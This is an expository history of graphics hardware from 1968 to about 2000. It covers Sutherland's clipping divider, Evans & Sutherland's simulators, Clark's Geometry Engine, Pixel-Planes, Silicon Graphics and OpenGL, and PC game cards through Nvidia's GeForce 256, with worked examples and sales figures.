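A line in the drawing goes through three machines on its way to the screen. The first is the matrix multiplier, which Charles Seitz designed. Once per picture, the computer works out a 4×4 matrix from the position of the head and loads it. The multiplier then fetches each end of each line and applies the vertex transform, with its 16 multiplications. Four multiplying units work side by side, so this takes four rounds and about 5 microseconds. The target works out at nearly three million multiplications a second:

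```
3,000 lines × 2 ends × 16 multiplications × 30 pictures = 2,880,000
```

The line then reaches the clipping divider, which was mostly the work of Robert Sproull, an undergraduate. It has to clip the line before doing the perspective division. A point behind the viewer has a negative distance, so dividing by it would put the point on the wrong side of the picture, and a point at distance zero would require division by zero.

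For each end of the line, the clipping divider sets four bits, which record whether that end is too far left, right, down or up. If both ends are too far left, no part of the line can be visible, and the machine drops it in under a microsecond. The same goes for the other three directions. Otherwise it searches for the edge of the picture by cutting the line in half repeatedly. Suppose that a line runs from x = 0, which is in view, to x = 16, which isn't, and that the picture ends at x = 11:

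```
 0 to 16: midpoint  8, in view       keep  8 to 16
 8 to 16: midpoint 12, out of view   keep  8 to 12
 8 to 12: midpoint 10, in view       keep 10 to 12
10 to 12: midpoint 11, on the edge   stop
```

The machine updates the other coordinates along with x, so it finishes with the exact point where the line leaves the picture. Finding each midpoint takes only an addition and a shift, a method Watkins later used to compare depths. In software, this would be slower than calculating the crossing point directly, but adders are much simpler to build than multipliers. The clipping divider has eight adders. Four find where the line enters the picture while the other four find where it leaves. They then work in pairs to do the divisions. The worst case takes 42 clock cycles of 250 nanoseconds, or 10.5 microseconds.

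The last machine, a commercial line generator, turns the two end points into voltages that sweep the electron beam across the tube. This takes 3 to 36 microseconds, depending on the length of the line, with an average of 10.

All three machines work at the same time on different lines. Each one raises a flag when it has a result, and the next machine takes that result as soon as it can accept another line. A line may need 30 microseconds to pass through all three, but a new one comes out about every 10. This is the graphics pipeline in hardware, and like a modern GPU, it favors finishing more work per second over finishing each item sooner.

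When Sutherland wrote his report in August 1968, the clipping divider was running at about half its intended speed, and the whole system had worked only briefly before he moved it to Utah. The system drew a small cube and a room with letters on its walls, both as transparent wire frames. Sutherland thought removing hidden lines was beyond the equipment's capability at the time. But the clipping divider had a mode that only checked whether an edge crossed a given square, the central test in Warnock's algorithm, and he and Sproull believed this would make real-time hidden-line removal possible.

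The matrix multiplier could also work without the display. It could take numbers from the computer's memory and put the products back there, which according to Sutherland added "appreciably" to the computer's own arithmetic power. So in 1968 at least one piece of graphics hardware could already do calculations unrelated to graphics, as long as they were set up as 4×4 matrices.

### Lines for sale

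Evans and Sutherland founded their company in 1968. The Rockefeller family's venture investors backed it but declined to take a controlling share. The founders planned to sell graphics for scientific purposes, such as pictures of molecules. Sutherland said in his oral history that the plan "wasn't right but it was fairly sensible."

The first product was the Line Drawing System, or LDS-1, which Sutherland designed. The University of Utah's *High Performance Computing* dates the first shipment to August 1969. Like the Harvard hardware, the LDS-1 transformed and clipped lines digitally before drawing them. Ed Cheadle, an engineer whom Evans had found in Salt Lake City, designed the analogue circuits that moved the beam. The eye notices when a line bends or misses the next one even slightly, so Cheadle's final adjustment was to twist or untwist pairs of wires until their capacitance was exactly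 right. His demonstration showed a tumbling F-4 fighter drawn in thousands of lines.

The University of Utah calls the LDS-1 the first commercial graphics machine, but this is doubtful. Contributors to Wikipedia's *Talk:Line Drawing System-1* point out that Adage, a Boston company, announced a family of graphics terminals in 1967 and was demonstrating 3D pictures on the larger models by that December. Adage apparently used blanking instead of clipping, which means the beam still traces the parts of the drawing that are out of view, but with the current switched off. A complicated drawing therefore flickers even when the user has zoomed in on one corner of it. If that's right, the LDS-1 was probably the first product with the full sequence of digital transform and clipping, but Adage was already selling 3D terminals.

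Machines like these were expensive. Fiasconaro complained in *A Computer-Controlled Graphical Display Processor* (1970) that every commercial display was either very expensive or bad at moving pictures. Sutherland wrote in Scientific American's *Computer Displays* (1970) that the display processor made up more than half the cost of many systems, and that manufacturers had made little progress in standardising it.

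In the mid-1970s, Evans & Sutherland introduced the Picture System. *The Architecture of THE PICTURE SYSTEM*, a company paper by Callan, explains how it kept the price down. The machine worked with an unmodified PDP-11, a popular small computer, and every part of the central path from transform to display was standard. A removable part needs its own connectors and packaging, and engineers have to make sure everything else works without it, so making a feature optional can cost more than including it in every machine. A later model, the Picture System II, sold for $68,500.

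The Picture System took about 20 microseconds to process a point, four times as long as the Harvard design. It made up for some of this with a buffer that stored the finished end points, so it could redraw them as often as necessary. The Harvard hardware had to recalculate every line each time it redrew the screen. The Picture System might redraw the screen 40 times a second to prevent flicker but calculate a new picture only 15 times a second, which was enough for smooth movement. At that rate it could move about 3,300 points. It could keep 11,000 lines on the screen if they were short and connected.

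As with the Harvard multiplier, a program could read the results back into the computer's memory after the transform, after clipping or at the end. Callan suggests using these results to make printed copies, or to do slow work such as shading and hidden-line removal in software.

### Solid pictures and the price of memory

Evans & Sutherland also sold a machine for drawing pictures of solid objects, which had Watkins's line-by-line method built into its circuits. *Computer Graphics/Imaging Display Hardware History* dates this "Watkins Box" to 1972. Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland paid about $500,000 for one, more than half of ARPA's average yearly funding for Utah.

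Such machines were hard to build and keep running. Workers connected the circuit boards by hand, wrapping wires around pins, and nobody could be sure that every wire was in the right place. Sutherland remembers tracking down a fault at an installation in Cleveland, though he doesn't say which machine it was. At two in the morning, using a microscope borrowed from the hospital, he found a single bad contact on one chip, caused by the wrong cleaning fluid.

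The frame buffer followed in 1974, developed by Jim Kajiya, Sutherland and Cheadle. It stored 8 bits per pixel, so a full-colour picture took three frame buffers, one each for red, green and blue. In February 1974 Thornhill and Cheek (1974), two engineers at Adage, put the price of display memory at a cent a bit or less, down from 10 cents. At a cent a bit, the memory for one frame buffer of 512 by 512 pixels cost about $21,000 instead of $210,000, and the memory for full colour cost about $63,000.

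Line drawings remained much cheaper to store. The Picture System's standard buffer held 8,192 words of 36 bits, or about 295,000 bits, which cost about $3,000 at a cent a bit. The system could also place the end of a line at any of 4,096 by 4,096 positions. A frame buffer with that resolution would have needed 64 times as much memory as one with 512 by 512 pixels. Users who didn't need solid surfaces therefore had good reasons to stay with lines, even after frame buffers went on sale.

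### General Electric's scenes for NASA and the Air Force

Pilots can't do without solid surfaces. A trainee who comes in to land has to judge height and speed from the look of the ground, and a simulator has to supply that view. Before computers could draw it, simulators used film, or a television camera that travelled over a large scale model of the landscape. Schumacher, Brand and colleagues (1969), in *Study for Applying Computer-Generated Images to Visual Simulation*, list the drawbacks. Film and models restrict where the pilot can fly, and the camera can't keep near and far objects in focus together. A landscape that consists only of numbers doesn't have these problems, and an instructor can exchange it for another one easily. (The lead author is the Robert Schumacker who ordered surfaces with imaginary planes. The report spells his name with an h.)

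General Electric had been building such systems for years. In August 1964 it installed a machine at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston that drew three views of an endless patterned plain. Its successor there added solid objects but could draw only 240 edges in a whole scene, and a single picture of an Apollo spacecraft used all of them. In his Harvard report, Sutherland described this machine as the only existing real-time solution to the hidden-line problem and called it "very expensive".

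The Houston machine drew objects from flat faces with straight edges and stars as single dots. For the ground, it stored patterns of square cells in what the engineers called maps. For each point on the screen, it worked out which spot on the ground the viewer would see there and looked up that spot's colour in the map. It used four patterns, one nested inside another, so that finer detail appeared as the viewer came down. This was a form of real-time texture mapping, several years before Catmull's dissertation. The idea of looking up colours by position on a surface therefore did not begin at Utah, although the Houston machine could only put repeating patterns on a flat plane, while Catmull could wrap a photograph around a curved surface.

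Experience with the machine showed how much the ground patterns mattered. In one test scene, the engineers used nearly all the edges to draw an airport. Once the airport was out of sight, the pilot had almost nothing to judge position, height or speed by.

The 1969 study was for the Air Force, which wanted to train pilots for landings, formation flying and air-to-air combat, and asked for at least 500 edges in each of two views. Schumacher and colleagues thought this would cover an airport with two marked runways, the main taxiways and several buildings. Dusk was the hardest case because both the buildings and the lights are visible. A 10,000-foot runway with a light every 100 feet along both sides has about 200 lights. The taxiways need about 200 more, and approach lights and warning lights bring the total to roughly 500. The engineers planned to draw each light as a dot of fixed size. On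 the ground, a nearby runway light should look up to six times as wide as the dot, but from the air the error disappears.

### Why pilot training paid

An hour in a simulator often replaces an hour in an aircraft, which burns fuel, wears out its engines and can crash. An air force or an airline can therefore spend a great deal on a simulator and still save money, whereas a chemist who wants to turn a molecule on a screen has cheaper options, such as a plastic model. Flight training also created a steady demand for better machines, because 240 or 500 edges were too few to draw a convincing landscape.

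Evans & Sutherland entered this market by hiring people from General Electric, among them Schumacker and Rodney Rougelot, who joined in 1972. According to Sutherland, they turned the company's graphics into a "very profitable and very successful" pilot-training business. He says he had little to do with its success.

NASA also became a customer. Weinberg, in *Computer Graphics in Support of Space Shuttle Simulation*, cites the final report on a contract for an improved scene generator, which Evans & Sutherland delivered in October 1977. The simulator laboratory in Houston had begun with General Electric's machine in the 1960s, and by the late 1980s, according to *History of visual systems in the Systems Engineering Simulator*, its newest system was an Evans & Sutherland CT6. The company later sold simulators for ships and land vehicles, and projection systems for planetariums. Sutherland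 had left by then. He says the company had become too big for him to be comfortable, and he also wanted his children to grow up somewhere more cosmopolitan.

### Why the company didn't lead cheap graphics

In the 1970s Evans & Sutherland had the experience, the patents and many of the best people in computer graphics, yet other companies brought 3D graphics to ordinary engineers and then to homes. Sutherland had seen cheap displays coming, so a lack of foresight doesn't explain this. In a 1970 article he wrote that television-style displays used much cheaper parts than line-drawing ones, because factories already mass-produced those parts for television sets. He expected such displays to become common "within a very few years", and four years later his company had a frame buffer.

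The price of memory is a better explanation for the early years. Sutherland says that in the days of the LDS-1, the memory for a million pixels was too expensive even to think about. By 1974 the price had fallen at least tenfold, and it kept falling, so it can't explain what the company did in the 1980s.

The company also lost valuable expertise as people left, especially in chip design, which was becoming more important. The University of Utah lists Warnock, Catmull and Jim Clark, who later founded Silicon Graphics, among its former employees. Sutherland moved to California and later taught at Caltech, where he worked with the chip designer Carver Mead. But he gives personal reasons for leaving, and nothing in his account suggests that the company had rejected a proposal from him for a cheap machine.

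The most convincing explanation is the simulator business. Its customers bought a few machines at a time, wanted the best picture available and could pay for it. A company with such customers has little reason to build a worse machine for a tenth of the price. The evidence is mostly Sutherland's recollection of where the profits came from, but the company's later choices are consistent with it. When it branched out in 1985, it moved further upmarket by developing a supercomputer, the ES-1. It shipped the first ones in 1989 and stopped the project in 1990, as supercomputer buyers were moving to cheaper systems built from standard parts. Ohio State University's *Flight Simulation* records that the company eventually sold graphics accelerators for workstations as well. Clark had already helped create that market with chips that did the work of the LDS-1's transform and clipping circuits.

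## Graphics moves onto chips: the Geometry Engine, Pixel-Planes and Silicon Graphics, 1979–1995

In the 1970s engineers built graphics machines by wiring together large numbers of small standard chips. One custom chip could replace many of them, but only specialists at semiconductor companies designed chips. Around 1979 people outside those companies began designing chips too, including two Utah graduates with money from DARPA, the new name for ARPA. Jim Clark, at Stanford, designed a chip for the first half of the graphics pipeline, which works on the corners of polygons. Henry Fuchs, at the University of North Carolina, worked on the second half, which deals with pixels.

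### How universities came to make chips

A chip consists of several layers, each with its own pattern. The designer draws the patterns, and a factory turns the drawings into masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the patterns on a slice of silicon. Each factory had its own rules about how narrow wires could be and how close together they could run. Lynn Conway, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), recalls in her memoir *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* (2012) that the rules for a single manufacturing process often ran to 40 pages or more. Designers had to redraw everything for each new process.

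In 1977 Conway replaced the lengths in these rules with ratios. She took the coarsest of a factory's minimum sizes, halved it and called the result λ. Metal wires had to be at least 3λ wide, and wires on the two layers below at least 2λ. If λ is 2.5 micrometres, these widths are 7.5 and 5 micrometres. The same drawing still works in a finer process, with a smaller λ. The rules fitted on two pages. The designs came out somewhat larger than necessary, but the number of transistors that fitted on a chip was doubling about every two years, so Conway thought it was better to finish quickly and move to the next process. She and Carver Mead of Caltech published the method in a textbook for people who knew how to design computers but not transistors.

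Masks and wafers were still expensive, but researchers at Caltech had found that many small designs could share one set of masks. Conway did this when she taught the method at MIT in 1978. According to the *VLSI Timeline*, her students' 19 projects went to PARC over the ARPAnet, the agency's computer network, on 6 December, and the students had their chips on 18 January. A year later, about a dozen universities took part in a larger trial that produced chips for 82 projects by 124 designers (Conway 1982, *The MPC Adventures*). Martin Newell, who had made the Utah teapot, helped develop the software that collected and merged the designs. By the mid-1980s, DARPA was operating a fabrication service of this kind, called MOSIS.

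### Inside the Geometry Engine

Clark wrote that his project probably wouldn't have happened without the resources Conway provided early on. Xerox's laboratory made the first fully working copy of Clark's chip, the Geometry Engine. *The Geometry Engine* (Clark, 1982) describes a system of up to twelve identical copies of the chip in a row. A code that each chip receives when the machine starts up determines which of twelve jobs it does.

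Every chip has four arithmetic units that work side by side. They handle floating-point numbers, which store the digits and the scale separately, as in 3.2 × 10⁵, so one drawing can contain both a bolt and the bridge it belongs to. The units consist of many copies of one small circuit that handles a single bit. This kind of repetition suited the Mead–Conway method, because Clark only had to draw the circuit once. Peddie (2020), in *Famous Graphics Chips*, counts 1,344 copies in the full system, which is 12 chips × 4 units × 28 bits. (Clark's patent gives 32 bits per number, so the count probably comes from an earlier version.)

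A point passes through the chips in this order:

1. **Transform: four chips.** Each computes one of the four new coordinates in the vertex transform. The chips also hold a stack of up to eight matrices. To draw an aeroplane's propeller, a program saves the aeroplane's matrix on the stack, multiplies the current matrix by the propeller's own movement and draws the blades. It then takes the saved matrix back and carries on with the wings.
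2. **Clip: four to six chips.** Each handles one boundary of the view: left, right, top, bottom, and optionally a nearest and a farthest distance. If a line crosses the boundary, the chip searches for the crossing point. One arithmetic unit keeps track of the distance from the boundary and the other three keep track of the coordinates.
3. **Scale: two chips.** These divide by w for perspective and fit the result to the screen. The job leaves two arithmetic units free, so Clark used them to calculate a second horizontal position for the other eye. Stereo pictures therefore took no extra time.

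Much of this came from the Harvard hardware of 1968. The clipping chips use the same halving search as the clipping divider, which Clark (1984) cites in his patent, *Geometric Processing System Utilizing Multiple Identical Processors*. The patent also lists earlier patents by Evans, Sutherland and Charles Seitz, who designed the Harvard matrix multiplier.

The system did the equivalent of 5 million floating-point operations a second and finished a point every 15 microseconds. That comes to 75 operations per point, of which the transform takes 28. For a picture made of four-sided polygons, redrawn 30 times a second, the limit is:

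```
1,000,000 / 15    = 66,667 points per second
66,667 / 30       =  2,222 points per picture
2,222 / 4         =    555 polygons per picture
```

The limit is 740 triangles if they are separate. The 2,500-face model of New York harbour from the 1974 survey would have taken 0.15 seconds to process if each face had four corners, so the picture would have changed fewer than seven times a second.

The Geometry Engine's breakthrough was its size rather than its speed. It did work comparable to earlier hardware's, in floating point, on a dozen chips that a small company could put in a workstation. The Harvard multiplier had transformed a point in 5 microseconds, three times as fast as the Geometry Engine, though it did only that one step. Evans & Sutherland's Picture System took 20 microseconds. Clark expected all twelve chips to fit on one within about five years.

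### A processor for every pixel

The Geometry Engine calculated where the corners of a polygon belonged on the screen, and other circuits had to fill in the pixels between them. Fuchs thought filling in the pixels was harder. Fuchs and Johnson pointed out in *An Expandable Multiprocessor Architecture for Video Graphics* (1979) that affordable line-drawing systems could already transform and clip in real time, while systems that drew solid surfaces in real time cost $500,000 or more.

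Fuchs and Johnson proposed using a depth buffer and dividing the screen among many processors. A central controller would send each polygon to every processor, and each processor would handle its own set of pixels, spread evenly across the screen, such as every fourth pixel of every fourth row. This interleaving meant that even a small polygon would give several processors work. A depth buffer wastes work on hidden surfaces, but the 1974 survey had estimated an average of only three surfaces per pixel, and they judged that cheap chips made this waste acceptable. They noted that the design could extend to one processor per pixel, "although this seems impractical".

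Two years later, Fuchs and Poulton, in *Pixel-Planes*, presented a design that effectively did this. It relies on the fact that the edges, depth and smooth shading of a flat triangle can all be written in the form Ax + By + C, where x and y are the position of a pixel. The machine broadcasts A, B and C, and every pixel gets the value for its own position at the same moment. Take a triangle with corners at (2, 1), (8, 1) and (2, 7):

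| Broadcast to every pixel | At pixel (4, 3) | At pixel (7, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| First edge: x − 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Second edge: y − 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Third edge: 9 − x − y | 2 | −3, so the pixel switches off |
| Depth: 0.5x + 8 | 10 | |
| Brightness: 0.1x + 0.2 | 0.6 | |

A pixel with a negative value at any edge lies outside the triangle and stays off until the next one. The remaining pixels then carry out the depth-buffer test simultaneously. A triangle that covers half the screen takes no longer than one that covers ten pixels.

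A separate multiplier for each pixel would have taken far too much silicon, so the pixels share the multiplication through a branching tree of adders. For a row of eight pixels, the first branch passes C to the left half and C + 4A to the right half. The next level adds 2A or nothing, and the last adds A or nothing. The eight pixels then hold C, C + A, C + 2A and so on up to C + 7A. The tree needs only about one small adder per pixel, and each adder processes its numbers one bit at a time.

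The processors and the tree took up about 30 per cent of each chip's working area, and memory took up the rest. Each pixel's memory was next to its processor, so depths didn't have to travel between chips to be compared. This largely avoided the slow memory access that had held back the depth buffer in 1974.

*A VLSI-based High-performance Raster Image System* (Fuchs and Poulton, 1986) reports that the chips from MOSIS worked at full speed on the first attempt, although on average only a little over a fifth of those on a wafer were usable. The full machine, Pixel-Planes 4, needed 2,048 chips with 128 pixels each for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Its frame buffer could draw up to 900 amperes of current. The machine rendered 39,000 smooth-shaded polygons a second, or 1,300 per picture at 30 pictures a second.

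Because the processors followed whatever instructions the controller broadcast, they could do more than draw triangles. One engineer worked out how they could bring out detail in medical scans. The task took about five minutes on a VAX-11/780, a common minicomputer, and he expected Pixel-Planes to do it in a few seconds.

### Pixel-Planes 5

The design's main weakness was idle hardware. A triangle of 100 pixels used 100 processors and left the other 262,044 idle. In *A Heterogeneous Multiprocessor Graphics System Using Processor-Enhanced Memories* (1989), Fuchs, Poulton and colleagues also admit that Pixel-Planes 4 was too large and expensive for anyone outside research. They were still building its successor, so most of the paper's speed figures are goals, estimates or simulations.

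Pixel-Planes 5 could have up to 16 separate arrays of 128 by 128 pixel processors. That was as many processors as its predecessor had, but the new machine could draw 16 triangles in different places at once. It divided a screen of 1,280 by 1,024 pixels into 80 squares and sorted the polygons by square. Each array drew one square and then moved on to the next available one. The target was a million Phong-shaded triangles a second. To make this feasible, the arrays stored the surface normal at each pixel and calculated the lighting only after they had processed all the polygons in a square, so they never lit surfaces that later turned out to be hidden.

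The machine also had up to 32 floating-point processors, which users could program in C, and a fast ring network linking all its parts. Programs could use the pixel arrays for calculations unrelated to the screen. To draw a medical scan of 256 × 256 × 256 points, for example, Fuchs and colleagues planned to store 64 points with each pixel processor. The arrays would calculate colours and transparency for the whole scan, and the floating-point processors would fetch the points they needed to trace lines of sight through it. In another program, the arrays worked out which surfaces in a room a lamp would light and sent the result to a floating-point processor instead of the display.

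This was close to a general parallel computer, but all 16,384 processors in an array had to carry out the same instruction at the same time, working on one bit at a time. Each had only 208 bits of fast memory, enough for six 32-bit numbers. Arithmetic that needed more memory or precision was better suited to the 32 floating-point processors.

### Silicon Graphics

Clark founded Silicon Graphics in 1981 with a group that included Kurt Akeley, a Stanford doctoral student who had proposed pixel-filling hardware to go with the Geometry Engine. The company's first product, in 1983, was a graphics terminal for use with a larger computer. In 1984 it introduced workstations that could run on their own.

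Silicon Graphics' early machines were much better at processing geometry than at drawing pixels. They could fill polygons with flat colours, but memory was still too expensive for a depth buffer, so software had to remove hidden surfaces. Akeley (1993), in *RealityEngine Graphics*, says such machines suited wire frames better than solid objects. By 1988 memory was cheaper and the company could order custom chips more easily, so its GT machine could do depth buffering and smooth shading with little loss of speed. Akeley and Jermoluk (1988), in *High-performance polygon rendering*, give its speed as 100,000 lighted four-sided polygons a second, six times the limit of the original twelve Geometry Engines.

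The RealityEngine, which Akeley described in 1993, added texture mapping and smooth edges at full speed. The largest version had 353 processors. A triangle goes through them like this:

1. One command processor reads the triangle and sends it to one of 12 geometry processors, which transforms, lights and clips it.
2. A shared connection then broadcasts the triangle to 20 fragment generators. Each is responsible for a twentieth of the screen's pixels, finely interleaved, and works out which of its own pixels the triangle covers. It also looks up their texture colours.
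3. Each fragment generator passes its results to 16 image engines, 320 in total, which compare depths and store colours. Every image engine has its own memory chip.

The interleaving is essentially the scheme Fuchs and Johnson proposed in 1979. Fuchs had since moved on to a processor for every pixel, but commercial machines kept the cheaper arrangement, in which each processor serves many pixels and can use ordinary memory chips. The RealityEngine's designers also used extra memory to gain speed. Each of the 20 fragment generators had a complete copy of the textures, so none had to wait for another to read them.

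The machine could draw more than a million textured triangles and 240 million pixels a second. That is enough to draw every pixel on a 1,280 by 1,024 screen about six times per picture, at 30 pictures a second. Engineers at the company soon saw other uses for the texture circuits. In *Texture Mapping as a Fundamental Drawing Primitive*, Haeberli and Segal (1993) surveyed several, including warping images and projecting a picture onto a scene like a slide.

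### OpenGL

Programmers used these machines through IRIS GL, a library of drawing commands that had no precise definition. When the company built a new model, its engineers sometimes had to run experiments on the old one to find out what a combination of commands did, and then make the new machine do the same. In Cesium's podcast interview *A History in Computer Graphics with Kurt Akeley*, Akeley recalls that the lack of a precise definition became a serious problem once IBM licensed the library for its own computers. One of the interviewers had worked on moving a graphics program to IBM's version and never got it to work.

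Kurt Akeley led the work on OpenGL, which Silicon Graphics released in 1992 to replace its earlier graphics library, IRIS GL. He calls OpenGL a contract between the people who build graphics systems and the people who use them. The specification defines what picture should result when a program sends the corners, colours and textures of a triangle, but leaves the method to the manufacturer. Another firm could therefore design different circuits and write a driver, which is software that translates OpenGL commands into instructions for its own chip. If the chip lacked a feature, the driver could use the CPU for that part, slowly but correctly. Tests checked whether a product followed the specification.

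This mattered commercially because a new graphics chip is worth little without programs that use it, and software companies don't want to rewrite their programs for every chip. With OpenGL, a newcomer's chip could run existing programs. Manufacturers could also add features as extensions, but they had to specify how each one worked with earlier extensions. Just as important in the long run, manufacturers could change the underlying circuits, because the OpenGL specification didn't require the hardware to remain a fixed set of wired-in steps.

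Silicon Graphics was giving up an advantage by helping its competitors, and Akeley told Cesium that Clark wasn't happy about it. Akeley thinks the company might have stayed strong a little longer with a private standard. At the time, though, he feared the company would become isolated and have to adopt a standard that others had designed. The main candidate was tied to the X Window System, which by his estimate ran on about 1 per cent of computers.

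### Falling prices and departing engineers

Prices fell unevenly, because the company used some of the progress in chips to build better machines and some to build cheaper ones:

| Product | Year | Starting price |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS 1000 terminal | 1983 | $22,500 |
| IRIS 1400 workstation | 1984 | $35,700 |
| 4D/60 workstation | 1987 | $74,000 |
| Personal IRIS workstation | late 1980s | $20,000 |
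| IrisVision card for PCs | 1991 | $4,995 |
| Indy workstation | 1993 | $4,995 |

Even $4,995 was a high price for someone who wanted to play games at home, and business users had little reason to put 3D hardware in a PC. The Canadian firm Matrox had already tried to sell a PC board that used the Geometry Engine in 1987. According to Peddie, it failed commercially because there were too few 3D programs for PCs. IrisVision didn't do much better, and IBM was its only major customer. Silicon Graphics spun the project off as Pellucid, which also struggled. Some of Pellucid's engineers later founded 3dfx, which made graphics cards for games. Others from Silicon Graphics joined Nvidia, which Akeley now describes as the company Silicon Graphics had wanted to become.

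## Game cards and the arrival of programmable shading, 1995–2003

Gary Tarolli, Scott Sellers and Ross Smith had worked at Pellucid, where they found that few people would buy 3D cards until there were games for them, and few studios would write 3D games until people had the cards. In 1994 they founded 3dfx with the investor Gordon Campbell, and this time they sought games first. According to *The Next Generation in Graphics, Part 3*, a history of the period, they spent 1995 trying to win over game developers with a simulation of their chips that ran on Silicon Graphics workstations. The chips, called Voodoo Graphics, shipped in September 1996, first in arcade machines and then on PC cards for $300. High-quality 3D otherwise still required a workstation that cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to 3dfx Interactive's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1998), a document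 for investors.

The Voodoo was cheap partly because it did only part of the rendering. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* explains that the first 3D cards for PCs left the transform, clipping and lighting of each vertex to the CPU. The card received triangles already in screen coordinates, filled in their pixels, applied textures and compared depths. It couldn't draw ordinary text and windows, so buyers needed a second card for those.

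3dfx's Voodoo card had a fast depth buffer, which stores a distance for each pixel. At 640 by 480 pixels and 16 bits per pixel, that takes 4.9 million bits of memory, which would have cost about $49,000 in 1974. The main rival, Rendition's Vérité, reached shops earlier and cost less, but it lost almost half its speed when a game turned depth buffering on, so programmers went back to sorting surfaces in software. The shooter *Quake* ran at 41 frames a second on a 200 MHz Pentium without a card and at 70 with a Voodoo. Memory prices then fell sharply, and by mid-1997 a Voodoo card cost less than $200. GameSpot's *3Dfx's Reasons to Boast* reported the company's claim that it took 87 per cent of US retail revenue from 3D-only cards that year, a category that excluded every card that also handled 2D.

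### Direct3D and Nvidia's curved surfaces

Each manufacturer had its own library of drawing commands. 3dfx's library, Glide, was a cut-down relative of OpenGL that worked only on 3dfx chips. Studios had to write a separate version of a game for each brand of chip, and *MechWarrior 2* had at least half a dozen versions. Microsoft wanted games to move to Windows, so in February 1995 it bought RenderMorphics, a British company with a 3D library that worked on any hardware. Microsoft released the result as Direct3D in June 1996. Like OpenGL, Direct3D relied on each manufacturer to write a driver for its own chip.

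Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia in 1993. Its first chip, the NV1, built objects from curved patches instead of triangles. Catmull had also been drawn to curved patches, because a few of them can describe a ball that would take hundreds of flat pieces. But Direct3D used triangles, and the NV1 could only imitate them by treating them as curved surfaces. According to TechSpot's *The Early Days of 3D Consumer Graphics*, an NV1 card with 4 megabytes of memory cost about $450, and most of its games came from Sega's Saturn console.

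Nvidia stopped selling the NV1 in early 1996. In its 1999 share prospectus, it blamed the chip's failure on the industry's adoption of Direct3D and OpenGL, but Direct3D came out after sales had stopped. The chip's price and the shortage of games for it probably explain much of the failure. Nvidia also abandoned a second chip, meant for a Sega console, and halved its research spending. According to the blog post *Nvidia's IPO on January 22, 1999*, the company had run out of money and survived on a $5 million investment from Sega.

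The next chip, the RIVA 128, drew triangles, supported Direct3D and handled both 2D and 3D graphics on its own. It went on sale in August 1997, and *3D Vendors Prepare for Rough Seas in '98* (Glaskowsky, 1997) called it "benchmark-leading".

ATI, a Canadian company founded in 1985, already sold large numbers of graphics chips to PC manufacturers when it released its first 3D chip. That chip had no depth buffer and ran games poorly, but the manufacturers bought the improved versions as well. TechSpot's *History of the GPU* gives ATI's 1998 sales as 1.15 billion Canadian dollars, with a profit of 168 million.

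### Where the money came from

The figures that 3dfx and Nvidia gave investors show how quickly the market grew:

| | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3dfx, revenue | none | $6.4 million | $44.1 million |
| 3dfx, research and development | $2.9 million | $9.4 million | $12.4 million |
| Nvidia, revenue | $1.2 million | $3.9 million | $29.1 million |
| Nvidia, research and development | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | $7.1 million |

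Both companies lost money in all three years, so investors who expected a boom in games paid for part of this research. The boom came, and Nvidia took in $158.2 million in the year to January 1999, according to The Register's *nVidia revenues, profits way up* (1999). It took in almost as much, $148.5 million, in just the three months to April 2000, according to a later Nvidia filing. Nvidia spent $16.7 million on research and development in the nine months to late October 1998. At that rate, Utah's entire six-year ARPA grant, adjusted for inflation, would have funded Nvidia's research and development for about a year.

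In *Microprocessor Report*, Glaskowsky (2000), in *PC 3D Prepares for PlayStation*, reported sales for 1999 of 21.9 million chips for ATI, 16.6 million for Nvidia and only 3.3 million for 3dfx, out of about 81 million. (Counts for earlier years vary wildly. Nvidia's prospectus cites an estimate of 4.9 million 3D chips for 1997, while the growth figures in Tech Monitor imply about 41 million. Part of the gap may come from cheap chips that had 3D functions but drew 3D more slowly than the CPU did.)

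Games seem to have driven the rapid improvement of 3D chips, while PC buyers in general shared the cost. Most of these chips went into ordinary PCs, and many of the buyers never played a 3D game. But office work didn't need chips to improve so quickly. Glaskowsky, who called 3D gaming the technology driver of the market, thought 3D chips became four times as fast during 1999.

3dfx didn't last. In December 1998 it agreed to buy STB Systems, a card manufacturer, for $141 million in stock so that it could sell its own cards. The other card manufacturers, now its competitors, turned to Nvidia for chips. Two years later Nvidia bought most of 3dfx's patents and other intellectual property.

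### The GeForce 256 and the "first GPU"

While the cards got faster at filling pixels, the CPU still had to transform and light every vertex. PC processors were weak at floating-point arithmetic, and by 1999 they couldn't supply triangles as fast as the cards could draw them. Nvidia's GeForce 256, released that year, put vertex transformation and lighting on the same chip as the pixel circuits. S3 had announced a chip with the same feature earlier, but Nvidia shipped first.

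The chip took over work that the Geometry Engine had done in workstations. Montrym and Moreton, in *GeForce4*, put the first two GeForce generations at 25 million polygons and a billion pixels a second. The largest RealityEngine could draw a little over a million textured triangles and 240 million pixels a second. The immediate benefit to players was modest because many games already ran at close to the 60 frames a second that displays could show, and few had more detailed models. Glaskowsky expected people with slow CPUs to gain the most.

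Nvidia called the GeForce 256 the first GPU. Peddie (2017), in *How Did We Ever Live without GPUs?*, disputes this. He credits 3Dlabs with using the abbreviation first, for a "geometry processing unit" in 1999, and names Texas Instruments' TMS34010 of 1986 as the first truly programmable graphics chip. Sony had already used "GPU" for the graphics chip in its 1994 PlayStation.

Whether the GeForce 256 was the first GPU depends on what counts as a GPU. The earlier TMS34010 ran programs but had no circuits for 3D. Nvidia's claim is strongest if a GPU means a single mass-market PC chip that handles both vertices and pixels, and Peddie himself later described the GeForce 256 as the first "fully-integrated" GPU. The title hardly matters for neural networks, because the GeForce 256's 3D circuits were fixed-function and couldn't run programs.

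### One lighting formula for every game

Glaskowsky had argued that vertex calculations suited dedicated circuits because they needed "little flexibility", but game makers soon wanted more. The lighting formula built into the chip was close to Warnock's of 1969, and the chip spread the results across each triangle by Gouraud's method. A studio could change the colours, the lights and the sharpness of the highlight, but not the formula, so it couldn't, for example, make skin glow faintly at the edges or give a whole game the flat tones of a cartoon.

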